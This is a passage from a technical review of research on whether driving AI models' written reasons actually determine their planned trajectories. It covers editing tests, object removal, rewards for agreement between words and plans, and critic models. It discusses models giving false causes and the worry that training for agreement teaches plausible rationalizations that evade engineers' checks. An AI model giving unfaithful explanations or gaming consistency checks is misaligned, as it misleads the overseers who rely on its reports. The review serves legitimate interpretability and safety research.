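Faithfulness can instead limit a car to reasons that contributed to its decision, while people's needs determine which of those reasons they hear. If the pedestrian and the van both contributed to the braking, a passenger might want to hear only about the pedestrian and an engineer about both. If the pedestrian played no part, the display shouldn't cite the pedestrian to either of them.

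## Does the trajectory depend on the stated reason?

If a car is to cite only the reasons that contributed to its driving, there must be a way to check which ones did. For a vision-language-action model (VLA), part of that check is whether the trajectory depends on the written reason at all. Researchers have tested this by training models without reasons, editing the reasons that trained models write, and changing the scene so that a model writes a different reason. In most of these tests, the written reasons had little effect on the driving, though the effect varied between models.

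### Driving as well without reasons or images

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a model on the same drives, leaving out different information each time. Their dataset, DriveMind, contains about 50,000 moments from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives. For each moment, the model receives images from eight cameras and text giving the car's speed, its movements over the past three seconds and the next point on its route. It then writes its reasoning, followed by the car's positions and speeds for the next three seconds.

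GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, wrote the reasoning that the models learned to imitate. It received the true positions of nearby objects and the path that the human driver went on to take. It had to explain that path without revealing that it had information about the future. So these reasons are rationalizations, like the labels that NVIDIA used for Alpamayo-R1.

Most versions started from Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives their results for three-second plans. The scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column is the average displacement error (ADE).

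| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, and it wrote reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
| All inputs, but no reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| No images and no reasons | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Reasons, but no past movements | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m |
| Reasons, but no past movements or current speed | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m |
| Reasons, but no past movements, current speed or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

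Writing reasons made almost no difference to the plans, and neither did camera images, even in scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross. In the open-loop test, the version with no images scored 90.81 on these scenes, and the version with images and reasons scored 90.14. A model without images can't detect a pedestrian, but if its input shows that the car is already stopped or slowing, it can plan for the car to stay stopped or keep slowing. A second base model, LLaVA, showed the same pattern.

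From these results, Song and colleagues propose the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, which says that current training methods produce reasoning as a by-product, while the plan comes mainly from the text about the car's speed, past movements and route. They also tried reinforcement learning, with rewards for accurate positions and speeds and for following the required format. The version that wrote reasons then scored 92.25, about the same as before.

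The table is good evidence that these models didn't need to write reasons to score well. It is weaker evidence about whether a model that does write reasons uses them, because each row is a separately trained model. One version might plan from its reasons while another learns to get the same score in a different way. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* makes this criticism. In a more direct test, reported in the current version of their paper, Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in the reasoning with a contradictory one, and the open-loop score was still 92.39.

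That figure is less impressive than it looks, because nuPlan's score is coarse. It checks whether a plan's errors stay below generous fixed limits. The average and final errors can each reach 8 meters before a scene fails on distance. A separate check counts a three-second plan as a miss only if some point on it is more than 6 meters from the recording. A plan that stops the car in the middle of the crosswalk could score the same as one that stops it at the line, so the contradictory decisions may have moved the trajectories by a few meters without affecting the score. The coarse scoring matters less for the first three rows of the table, where the ADEs agree to within a centimeter.

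The lower rows of the table, including the fall to 54.56, show that the models need to know how fast the car is going, as human drivers do, but not that the models ignore their reasons. Each set of images shows a single instant, so a model that doesn't receive the car's speed as text has no good way to work it out. A car covers 33 meters in three seconds at 40 km/h and 17 meters at 20 km/h, so any planner would do badly without knowing the speed, even one that followed its own reasoning exactly. The largest single drop in the table, about 25 points, came when the researchers removed the current speed.

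A better test of that kind gives the model slightly false information about its motion. Song and colleagues added a sideways component to the car's reported velocity, equal to a tenth of its speed. This moved the planned endpoint of the version with reinforcement learning sideways by about 8.7 meters. A car drifting sideways at a tenth of its speed would have to be traveling at over 100 km/h to move that far in three seconds, so the model greatly exaggerated the error. When the researchers instead mirrored the recent path, so that a car coming from the left appeared to come from the right, the model reversed the direction of its plan, but its stated reasoning often still supported the original direction. A planner can reasonably rely on a speed sensor, but here the trajectory followed the ego history and contradicted the model's stated reasoning.

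None of these results has margins of error. They also come from models that the researchers trained themselves, so they don't show how models built by companies behave.

### Editing the words and keeping the scene

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, published in October 2026, tests four finished models without retraining them. Two are NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. The others are AutoVLA, which writes its trajectory as a continuation of its text, and ORION, whose planner receives a vector from the language model instead of the words themselves. The researchers used 349 driving events from NVIDIA's data and 799 scenes from DriveLM. For each scene, they did the following:

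1. They let the model write its reason and plan a trajectory.
2. They replaced the reason with an edited one and had the model plan again, with the same images, ego history and random noise.
3. They measured the ADE between the two trajectories.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 with a paraphrase of the original reason, and subtracted the result.

The measured effect is therefore

effect = ADE(edited, original) − ADE(paraphrased, original)

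Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase matters because a change in wording may move the trajectory even when the meaning stays the same. If a contradictory reason moves the trajectory by 0.9 meters and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 meters, only 0.6 meters can be due to the change in meaning.

The researchers edited the text in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with meaningless dots, inserted a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), or negated the decision with a fixed template. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. All figures in the table are in meters.

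| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Dots | Decision from another scene | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
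| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Alpamayo 1.5 responded most to what the words meant. Its largest effect came from the rewritten decision:

0.639 / 3.28 ≈ 0.195

Changing the decision moved the trajectory a little over 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. This comparison only gives a sense of scale. It doesn't measure how much of the driving the words are responsible for, because blank cameras are an extreme input that the model would rarely receive on the road.

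The rewritten decision moved the end of the Alpamayo 1.5 trajectory by an average of 2.1 meters more than a paraphrase did. For comparison, suppose an edit changed "slowing for the pedestrian" to "keeping speed because the road is clear", and the model fully followed it. Over the 6.4 seconds that the model plans, a car that held 40 km/h would end up about 28 meters beyond one that slowed to 15 km/h. The average would be well below 28 meters even if the model followed every edit, because many edits concerned steering and would move the car by only a meter or two. But 2.1 meters is still hard to reconcile with a model that generally follows its text.

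Deleting the reason had practically no more effect on Alpamayo 1.5 than rewording it. This suggests that the original reasons usually added little to what the planner already had from the images and ego history. A contradictory reason can still pull the trajectory off course, so the text can influence the driving.

AutoVLA and ORION showed nearly the reverse. Deleting the text or replacing it with dots affected their trajectories more than changing its meaning did. They seem to need some text in that position, perhaps because they have never planned without it, but to depend much less on its content. However, the edits may understate how much the content matters. The researchers changed only the part of AutoVLA's long chain of reasoning that justifies the action, and in ORION's text they changed the justification that follows a recommended action. The unedited text may still have pointed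 to the original maneuver.

A weak response to a false reason can also be good, since a safe model should brake for a visible pedestrian whatever the stated reason. The test can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasons from one that checks them against the images and rejects the bad ones. It would help to look separately at scenes where either decision is reasonable, such as an obstacle that the car could pass on either side. In those scenes, a model that uses its reasons should change its trajectory to match the edited reason.

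The researchers say the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had only supervised fine-tuning, meaning it learned by imitating examples. NVIDIA's paper describes a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between the words and the trajectory, so these results don't show whether that stage works.

In a much smaller test, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 with reasons that called for incompatible maneuvers, and the model's trajectory didn't change at all. The paper tested this on one scene and presents it only as proof that such cases exist. The result is compatible with an average effect of 0.64 meters, because the reasoning could have no effect in some scenes and a larger effect in others.

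### Removing the object that the reason mentions

The researchers who edited the reasons also removed objects from the images to test whether the stated reasons came from the scene. They looked for reasons that mentioned a single removable object, such as a stopped truck, and used software to mark the object in every camera view and replace it with a plausible background. They checked the results by hand and threw out images in which something still revealed the object, such as the red glow of a missing car's taillights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote a new reason and planned a new trajectory.

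The new reasons stopped mentioning the missing object. This is encouraging, since a model that wrote about pedestrians out of habit would presumably have kept mentioning them. But the new trajectories didn't always match the new reasons. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

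The researchers compared the reasons and trajectories by inspection and reported no mismatch rate, so it is hard to know how common mismatches are. They also removed only objects that the model had mentioned, so the test can't find causes that the model left out. At the crosswalk, if the model mentioned only the pedestrian, they would have removed the pedestrian but had no reason to remove the van.

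### Writing "left" and ending up on the right

A simpler test in the same study uses unedited outputs to check whether a model that writes it will go left or right produces a trajectory that ends on that side.

| Model and scenes | Trajectory ended on the stated side | Share | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
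| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

The last column compares the median sideways position of trajectories when the model wrote "left" with the median when it wrote "right". For both Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted which side the trajectory ended on about as well as chance.

On a curved road, however, the side on which the endpoint falls can be misleading. A car that follows a bend of radius R for a distance s ends up roughly s²/2R to the side of its original heading. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 meters, the car is 3.6 meters to the right after 60 meters of driving. If it also moves 1 meter to the left to get around a parked truck, it still ends up 2.6 meters to the right. The test would count "nudge left" as false, although the car did nudge left. The researchers don't describe a correction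 for the shape of the road.

A car may also return to the middle of its lane after passing the truck, in which case the endpoint doesn't reflect the nudge. This could affect Alpamayo more than AutoVLA, because the paper's Alpamayo examples are small nudges within a lane, while a typical gap of 7 meters suggests that many of AutoVLA's statements were about real turns. A fairer measure would compare the car's position with the center of its lane as it passes the obstacle.

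Bends probably don't explain the whole result, because they should count against the model in some scenes and for it in others, and nudges to the left and right should still push the two medians apart. But with 155 scenes, the several meters of scatter from the shape of the road could hide a difference of a meter or less. The results are reason to doubt Alpamayo's stated directions, but they don't establish that the model contradicts itself more than half the time.

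### Demanding a stop without changing the plan

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), including NVIDIA's Marco Pavone, tested how Alpamayo 1.5 responds to a stationary obstacle in the lane ahead. They used pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one contained an obstacle, 8 to 30 meters away. At the six main test sites, 58.1% of the planned trajectories ran into the space the obstacle occupied.

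The model might have corrected itself as the car got closer, so the researchers also ran closed-loop tests in scenes reconstructed from real drives. In one test, the vehicle ahead stopped. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid it, the model slowed the car by about 2 meters per second, but the car still hit the vehicle in 13.

To find out what the plan depended on, Cercola and colleagues took 120 recorded clips and changed one input at a time. Removing the ego history changed the planned forward distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Replacing the written reason had the smallest effect of any change they tried. For steering, the cameras mattered much more relative to the ego history.

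To change what the model wrote, they then turned a stopped vehicle 8 meters ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of written reasons that required a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the car planned to travel increased by 0.41 meters.

This result may not show a complete separation of words and action, because most plans at 8 meters already brake nearly to a stop, though too late, and have little room to respond to a demand to stop. The mismatch may therefore lie as much in the first condition, where the car braked but the text seldom demanded it, as in the second. Also, if the 8 meters are measured to the vehicle's center, turning a typical car sideways moves its nearest surface more than a meter farther away, so driving slightly farther would make sense. Cercola and colleagues say that the test supports their other evidence and doesn't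 isolate the effect of the words. Repeating it at 20 or 30 meters would be more informative, because the car would have more room to choose how to brake.

### The obstacle is in the network

To check whether the collisions happened because the model failed to detect the obstacle, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal values for the images whether a scene contained one. It scored 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the planned trajectories ran into the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 meters away.

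This separates two faults that look the same from outside the car. If an engineer reads "stopping for the vehicle ahead" and then watches the car hit that vehicle, they might try to improve the model's vision, when the model already had the information and its plan didn't make enough use of it. Cercola and colleagues call this failure to use the information a "perception-action binding gap".

But, as the researchers acknowledge, a classifier can find information that the model never uses. The model may also represent that a vehicle is there without clearly representing that it requires braking. In the matched scenes, the classifier only had to tell a road with an obstacle from an empty one. It stopped working on the reconstructed scenes, and a retrained classifier was better at telling vehicles from empty road than at telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one.

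Their evidence from real drives is also less direct than it seems. In 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but hardly at all with the distance to the object (0.009). Most of those objects were vehicles parked at the curb, and none required the car to brake, so a good driver's plan wouldn't depend much on the distance to them either.

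### Making the car brake without using the words

Alpamayo's trajectory decoder might simply be unable to plan a hard stop. Cercola and colleagues ruled this out by adding a correction to each of the steps in which it refines the plan:

new a = old a + 0.1 × v(old a, o, R) − η × ∇E(old a)

Only the last term is new. The decoder still predicts v from o (the images and ego history) and R (the written reason). E is a penalty that grows as the plan goes past a safe stopping point. ∇E is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so subtracting it pushes the plan back, and η sets how strongly. The researchers didn't change any of the model's learned values.

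When the obstacle's exact position was supplied, the share of trajectories that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining failures at these sites came from obstacles 8 meters away, where a car or truck left too little room to stop. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none. The decoder could evidently plan a safe stop when the position was supplied.

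The correction is cautious. In those 24 scenes, the car typically stopped 18 meters short of the vehicle, which might annoy other drivers. The correction also relied on exact positions, which a real car doesn't receive. When the researchers instead estimated the position from the model's internal values for the images, the best version reduced the failure rate at a second set of sites from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% for exact positions. This version didn't work in the reconstructed scenes, where it couldn't reliably detect when a correction was needed.

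R appears only in v, the part of the formula that predates the correction, so the correction makes the car stop for the obstacle without making it act on its stated reason. If the display then showed "stopping for the vehicle ahead", the sentence might well be true, but because of the correction, not because the model had started to act on what it stated.

### Attention shares don't show what caused the plan

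Defenders of written reasoning have several replies to these studies. One concerns Song and colleagues' measurements of their model's attention to different parts of its input and text while it wrote the trajectory.

| Share of attention | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 17.1% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| Text about speed, past movements and route | 11.5% | 17.9% | 27.0% |
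| Images | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |

Song and colleagues conclude that the model relies almost entirely on the text about its motion and route. But the reasoning text received about a fifth of the attention, and before the final layer it received more than the motion and route text did. Attention shares also don't establish causes, as Kim and Canny's causal filtering showed for a steering network.

Given this reply, the attention figures no longer count as evidence against written reasons. The comparison of trained versions and the tests with false motion still do, because they measured what happened to the trajectory.

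### One model's result may not hold for another

A second reply is that VLAs differ in how much their stated reasons affect their trajectories, so the claim that the reasons have no effect is too general. Inserting a decision from another scene moved the trajectory of Alpamayo 1.5 by 0.475 meters and that of Alpamayo-R1 by 0.070 meters, although the two have the same architecture. Chembu and colleagues found an even wider spread with a different method. They described to each model a change to the scene, such as a traffic light turning red, and had it generate a new trajectory. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, compared with 42.0% for UniDrive-VLA and 17.5% for WiseAD.

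WiseAD adapted its trajectory sensibly in nearly half the cases, far more often than any other model. These prompts came from outside the model, so a model that responds to them may still produce trajectories that don't depend on the reasons it generates itself. But the results show that text can substantially affect a trajectory in some designs.

The reply leaves open the possibility that a VLA could be built to drive by its reasons, and it means developers have to test each model, and probably each new version. It doesn't show that the models in these studies drive that way. Even for Alpamayo 1.5, a contradictory decision moved the trajectory less than a fifth as far as blank cameras did. Senna, another driving model, chose to slow down or stop 12% of the time whether or not a stopped vehicle was in its path, even though its text often described the vehicle.

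Results can also differ for the same model. In one study, editing the reasons Alpamayo 1.5 gave had a clear effect. In another, replacing them had less effect than any other change, but that result covered only how far forward the car planned to travel. The words may affect steering more than speed, though neither study settles this. If they do, "nudging left for the truck" would deserve more trust than "slowing for the pedestrian", although the figures for stated directions show no sign of this.

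### Words and driving can share a cause

A stated reason can be useful even if it has no effect on the trajectory. Suppose a pedestrian causes the model to write "slowing for the pedestrian" and, separately, causes it to brake. The car would still brake if the sentence were deleted, but a passenger who read it would learn what the car was about to do and why. Similarly, people can use a falling barometer to predict a storm even though the barometer doesn't cause it.

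AutoVLA's text seems to predict its trajectory without much affecting it. The stated direction matched the trajectory about nine times in ten, but changing the stated decision barely moved the trajectory. The text is therefore useful to anyone who just wants to know which way the car will turn, even though an editing test alone would suggest that it is nearly worthless.

However, the shared cause may be an instruction rather than anything the model has seen. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, and if the instruction is to turn left, both the text and the trajectory can follow from that. The passenger then learns little more from the text than from the route on the navigation screen. For "slowing for the pedestrian" to be true, the shared cause has to be the pedestrian, so removing the pedestrian should change both the text and the braking.

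The reply supports using the text as a forecast, and sometimes as an explanation, but not as a way for people or software to control the car. If the text and the trajectory merely share a cause, correcting a bad reason won't correct the driving, and approving a good reason won't guarantee good driving. The forecast can also fail in the situations that matter most, when a hazard changes either the text or the trajectory but doesn't change the other enough.

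Cercola and colleagues tested a practical version of this idea by checking whether the written reasons called for caution and using that to decide when to apply their braking correction. A detector that used only the model's visual information caught 71% of the situations that needed correction. The text alone caught 55%, and the two together caught 87%, so the text contained information that the detector had missed. False alarms rose from 11% to 18%. With a better visual detector, though, adding the text caught only 0.9 percentage points more of the hazards and raised false alarms by 16.7 points.

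## Training the words and the trajectory to agree

The braking correction that Cercola and colleagues tested stops the car regardless of the written reason. Developers can instead train a VLA until its words and trajectory agree, or compare the two while the car drives and discard plans that contradict the text. Both approaches can reduce contradictions, but an explanation can match a maneuver and still give a false cause for it.

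### Rewards for a good reason and a matching plan

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 to imitate labeled reasons and then used reinforcement learning. The model produces several reasons and trajectories for the same scene, and each pair receives a score. Training makes pairs that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from what it learned by imitation.

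*Alpamayo-R1* describes three parts of the score:

1. A larger reasoning model compares the written reason with the scene's reference label and grades it from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the behavior and the causes both match, and a 0 means that the reason is unrelated or opposite.
2. Software converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behavior from the text. The pair gets 1 if they match for both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't. Text that the software can't interpret also gets 0.
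3. A third part rewards trajectories that stay close to the human driver's path, avoid collisions and don't jerk.

At the crosswalk, "slowing for the pedestrian" and "slowing for the van" would both get 1 for agreement if the car planned to brake, because the second part compares only the maneuver. The first part considers the cause, but its reference label comes from someone who wasn't driving. If the label mentions the pedestrian, a model that brakes because of the van gets a higher grade for citing the pedestrian than for giving its actual reason.

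NVIDIA tested these rewards on a small version of the model.

| Rewards used | Reasoning grade | Agreement | ADE | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

NVIDIA's headline gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in consistency come from comparing the first and third rows. In the second row, where NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the reasoning grade rose by the same 45%, but the reasons matched the model's own plans less often than before. The model had learned to write descriptions of the scene that matched the labels, but its driving hadn't improved to match.

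Adding the agreement reward fixed this. However, NVIDIA measured the improvement with the same grader, and apparently the same matching rule, that it used as rewards, so the higher scores mostly confirm that the training worked as intended. The lower ADE is better evidence of a real benefit, because the version in the third row received no reward for accurate trajectories.

The matching rule may also be unreliable. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, rebuilt it from NVIDIA's description and tested it on 100 pairs of reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5. Human annotators had found contradictions in 26 of the pairs. The rule caught nine of these and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 pairs that agreed. The original rule may work better than this reconstruction, but if it doesn't, the training sometimes rewarded contradictions and penalized agreement.

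*WorkDrive* (2026), which deals with driving through roadworks, uses a simpler rule. It compares the stated maneuver with the direction given by the trajectory's average curvature. That should work for a turn, but a car changing lanes steers one way and then back, so its average curvature is close to zero, like that of a car going straight.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The editing tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* allow a rough comparison between Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and a version of Alpamayo-R1 that wasn't. Swapping in a decision from another scene moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory almost seven times as far as Alpamayo-R1's. Yu and colleagues cite a separate simulator study, VLADriveBench, which also found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influenced its actions.

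This is the best evidence that such training can make the words matter more. The researchers treat reinforcement learning as the only difference between the two models, but Alpamayo 1.5 also learned to follow instructions and answer questions, which may have made it more responsive to text in general.

Stated directions still matched the trajectory's endpoint no better than chance, but that test may have been unfair on bends. In one example from Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left to avoid a trash bin, but its trajectory ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the center of the lane, the car did move left as the text stated, from 0.96 meters right of center to 0.54 meters left.

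The annotators could consider the shape of the road, so their figure of 26 contradictions in 100 is more trustworthy. It is still high for a model trained to avoid contradictions. The researchers chose scenes for variety and left out reasons that were themselves faulty, so the rate in ordinary driving could be quite different.

Foutter and colleagues checked whether better driving came with better reasons. They compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. For each scene, an annotator judged whether the two reasons differed in substance and whether each fit the image. The researchers separately recorded which version's trajectory was closer to the human driver's, sideways and along the road.

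The sideways error improved most reliably when the reasoning had improved too. But it also often improved when neither reason fit the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the older reason. The error along the road improved similarly whether or not the reasons fit the scene, as long as the two versions had written much the same thing. Training can therefore improve the driving without improving the explanation. The study can't establish how often this happens, because it divided only 200 scenes into six categories.

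### Five links from the scene to the trajectory

Foutter and colleagues argue that matching the final decision to the trajectory leaves too much unchecked. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision about speed and steering, then gives 24 positions covering the next six seconds. They check five links between these parts.

| Link | How it could fail at the crosswalk |
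|---|---|
| Image to description | The description mentions a cyclist who isn't there |
| Description to justification | The justification relies on a pedestrian whom the description leaves out |
| Justification to decision | The justification is that the pedestrian may step out, but the decision is to keep the current speed |
| Decision to trajectory | The decision is to yield, but the planned speed rises |
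| Justification to trajectory | The justification describes stopping, but the car slows only to 30 km/h |

The last link keeps the justification from describing a stop when the trajectory doesn't stop. Without it, both could fit "yield", which can mean either slowing or stopping.

Their critic, Pinocchio, checks the links automatically. To train it, the researchers collected 40,000 records in four equal groups. In the first group, Google's Gemini wrote explanations of human driving. The second contained the planner's outputs from before reinforcement learning. In the third, the researchers replaced one part of each record with the same part of a different record. In the fourth, Gemini added a subtle contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labeled each link as consistent or inconsistent, and the researchers trained Pinocchio, a much smaller model, to predict those labels.

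Pinocchio's accuracy was 87% on 250 records it hadn't trained on, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally. It did best at judging whether the decision followed from the justification (94%) and worst on the second link (78%). In the labeling instructions, this link actually compares the justification with the image and ignores the description. A planner could therefore write an accurate description that played no part in its justification, and no check would catch it.

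During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward was

reward = −ADE + Σ ln P(link is consistent) + format score

where P is the probability that Pinocchio gives to each link. The format score is 1 for a properly structured answer and −10 for anything else. Because of the logarithm, one bad link is expensive. If Pinocchio gives all five links a probability of 0.9, the middle term is −0.53. If it gives one of them 0.05 instead, the term falls to −3.42, which costs the planner as much as an extra 2.9 meters of average error.

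### Results on German roads

The researchers trained the planner on US scenes and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared Pinocchio with several other rewards, including a general-purpose model that graded outputs from 0 to 5 using NVIDIA's instructions. Each percentage below is the share of outputs that passed.

| Reward | ADE | All links | Image to description | Decision to trajectory | Justification to trajectory |
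|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory error only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Model judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Training with Pinocchio gave the highest overall consistency, but also about 15 centimeters more error than training on trajectories alone. Overall consistency was 3.9 percentage points higher than with the model judge in Germany and 2.4 points higher in the US. Descriptions fit the image better with the judge, and Foutter and colleagues suggest that Pinocchio's weaker accuracy on the links involving the scene carried over to the planner.

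Rewarding only accurate trajectories raised consistency by almost 16 points, even though that reward ignored the text. The descriptions barely improved, and most of the gain came from the two links to the trajectory. The planner probably already wrote sensible things about what a driver should do, and its trajectories became more sensible too. The text and the trajectory can therefore agree more because both match what a human driver would do, without either depending more on the other.

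Another reward in the study came closer to testing whether the trajectory depended on the words. It was high when the planner's trajectory was more probable given its own reason than given reasons for other maneuvers. Consistency with this reward was 43.9%, about the same as with a reward based on trajectory error alone. This figure may understate the reward's effect, because the study measured only whether words and trajectory agreed, not whether the planner had come to rely more on its words. Editing the trained planners' reasons would have shown whether any of the rewards made the trajectory depend more on the words.

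### Sixty-six added hazards

Foutter and colleagues expected consistent reasoning to help most in rare situations. They used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire, a wrong-way vehicle or a fallen cyclist, to 66 of the German scenes. Gemini then scored whether the text recognized the hazard, whether the trajectory responded to it, and whether the text and trajectory were consistent with each other and appropriate to the hazard.

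| Model | Text right | Trajectory right | Both right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with the model judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on trajectory error | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper describes the result in the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo. That is a difference of five successful scenes against three, which could easily be chance. All the models failed more than nine times in ten. The researchers treat the scores as a sign of direction, since none of the models had trained on AI-generated images.

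The other columns are evidence against the idea that the planner had learned to base its driving on its stated reasons. With Pinocchio, the trajectory responded properly in 21 scenes but the text was right in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the car's plan reacted to a hazard that the text did not identify correctly. If Gemini's scores are right, the image must often have influenced the trajectory without a correct reason in between.

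### Gemini as teacher and examiner

Gemini wrote the explanations that the planner first imitated, labeled the data for Pinocchio and scored the final results. Pinocchio's 87% is therefore its agreement with Gemini, and the planner's 61.4% is the share of outputs that Gemini accepted after the planner was trained against Pinocchio, which had learned to reproduce Gemini's labels.

The researchers checked Gemini against four human annotators, who labeled 100 records. Excluding ties, Gemini matched the majority between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the link. On most links, it disagreed with individual annotators about as much as they disagreed with one another. Judging whether a description fit the image was hard even for people, and one annotator often differed from the other three.

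This is good evidence that Gemini's labels were reasonable for those records, but the records came from before reinforcement learning. A planner that produces many outputs and keeps what scores well can drift toward whatever mistakes Pinocchio and Gemini share, so the people should also have judged a sample of its outputs after that training. The model judge's 57.5% is somewhat less exposed to this problem, since that judge wasn't trained on Gemini's labels.

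Vaguer sentences could raise the score without explaining the car's behavior any better. Gemini's instructions count a justification as consistent with the trajectory if it makes no specific claim about the car's movement. "Slowing to 15 km/h for the pedestrian" could fail, while "proceeding with care near the crosswalk" would pass with almost any trajectory. The results include no measure of how specific the sentences were. NVIDIA's rule has the opposite bias, because it gives zero to any reason it can't match to a definite maneuver.

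### When false reasons stop contradicting the plan

Contradictions between a car's words and its plan are useful because they alert engineers to a problem, as when the car writes that it is yielding but plans to speed up. A reward for agreement removes such warnings, and the model can earn it in two ways. It can start to plan according to its words, which would make the words more faithful. Or it can get better at predicting its own maneuver and writing a reason to fit, which would make the text a better forecast but leave the stated reason as doubtful as before.

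Suppose a model gives a false cause for 40 out of 100 maneuvers, and 15 of those explanations also contradict the trajectory. Training could remove all 15 contradictions and still leave all 40 causes false. An engineer who searched for contradictions would then find none. Pinocchio's reward has the same limit, since it doesn't encourage a model to replace a false cause that fits both the scene and the maneuver.

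Nobody has shown that rewards for agreement have made a driving model's false reasons harder to find, and Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to edited text, which suggests that some of its improvement was real. The possibility is still a good reason to keep some tests out of training. If developers reward agreement, they can no longer use it as independent evidence of faithfulness, but they can still test the model by editing its reasons or removing the pedestrian from the image. Those tests also become less useful as checks once they are used as rewards. The reward based on reasons for other maneuvers is already close to an editing test.

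### Discarding plans that contradict the words

A system can also enforce agreement without retraining the model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, did this for robot arms that write a plan in words before they move. In one of their examples, the plan is to pick up a can of soup, but the arm reaches for the cream cheese. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes its next step and proposes several sequences of movements.
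2. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence.
3. A separate vision-language model picks the outcome that best matches the written step.
4. The robot carries out only that sequence.

This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined skills in new ways. It also gives the words real influence, because a different written step would lead to a different choice. But the system can choose only from the plans the model proposes. In one set of tests, Alpamayo 1.5's plans hit every obstacle 8 to 12 meters ahead, so there might have been no safe plan to select.

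The method also assumes that the written plan is correct. That was reasonable for the robots, whose written plans were always correct on one set of familiar tasks. Alpamayo 1.5's written plans are much less reliable. Yu and colleagues had annotators judge 150 of its reasons without using the trajectories. The annotators found 50 unreliable, mostly because they cited something the images didn't support. They judged 40 of 52 reasons for following another vehicle to be reliable, but only 16 of 42 reasons for lane changes. In one case, a car was approaching in the opposite lane when the model wrote that it would nudge left to overtake. Enforcing agreement would have favored the trajectory that steered toward that car.

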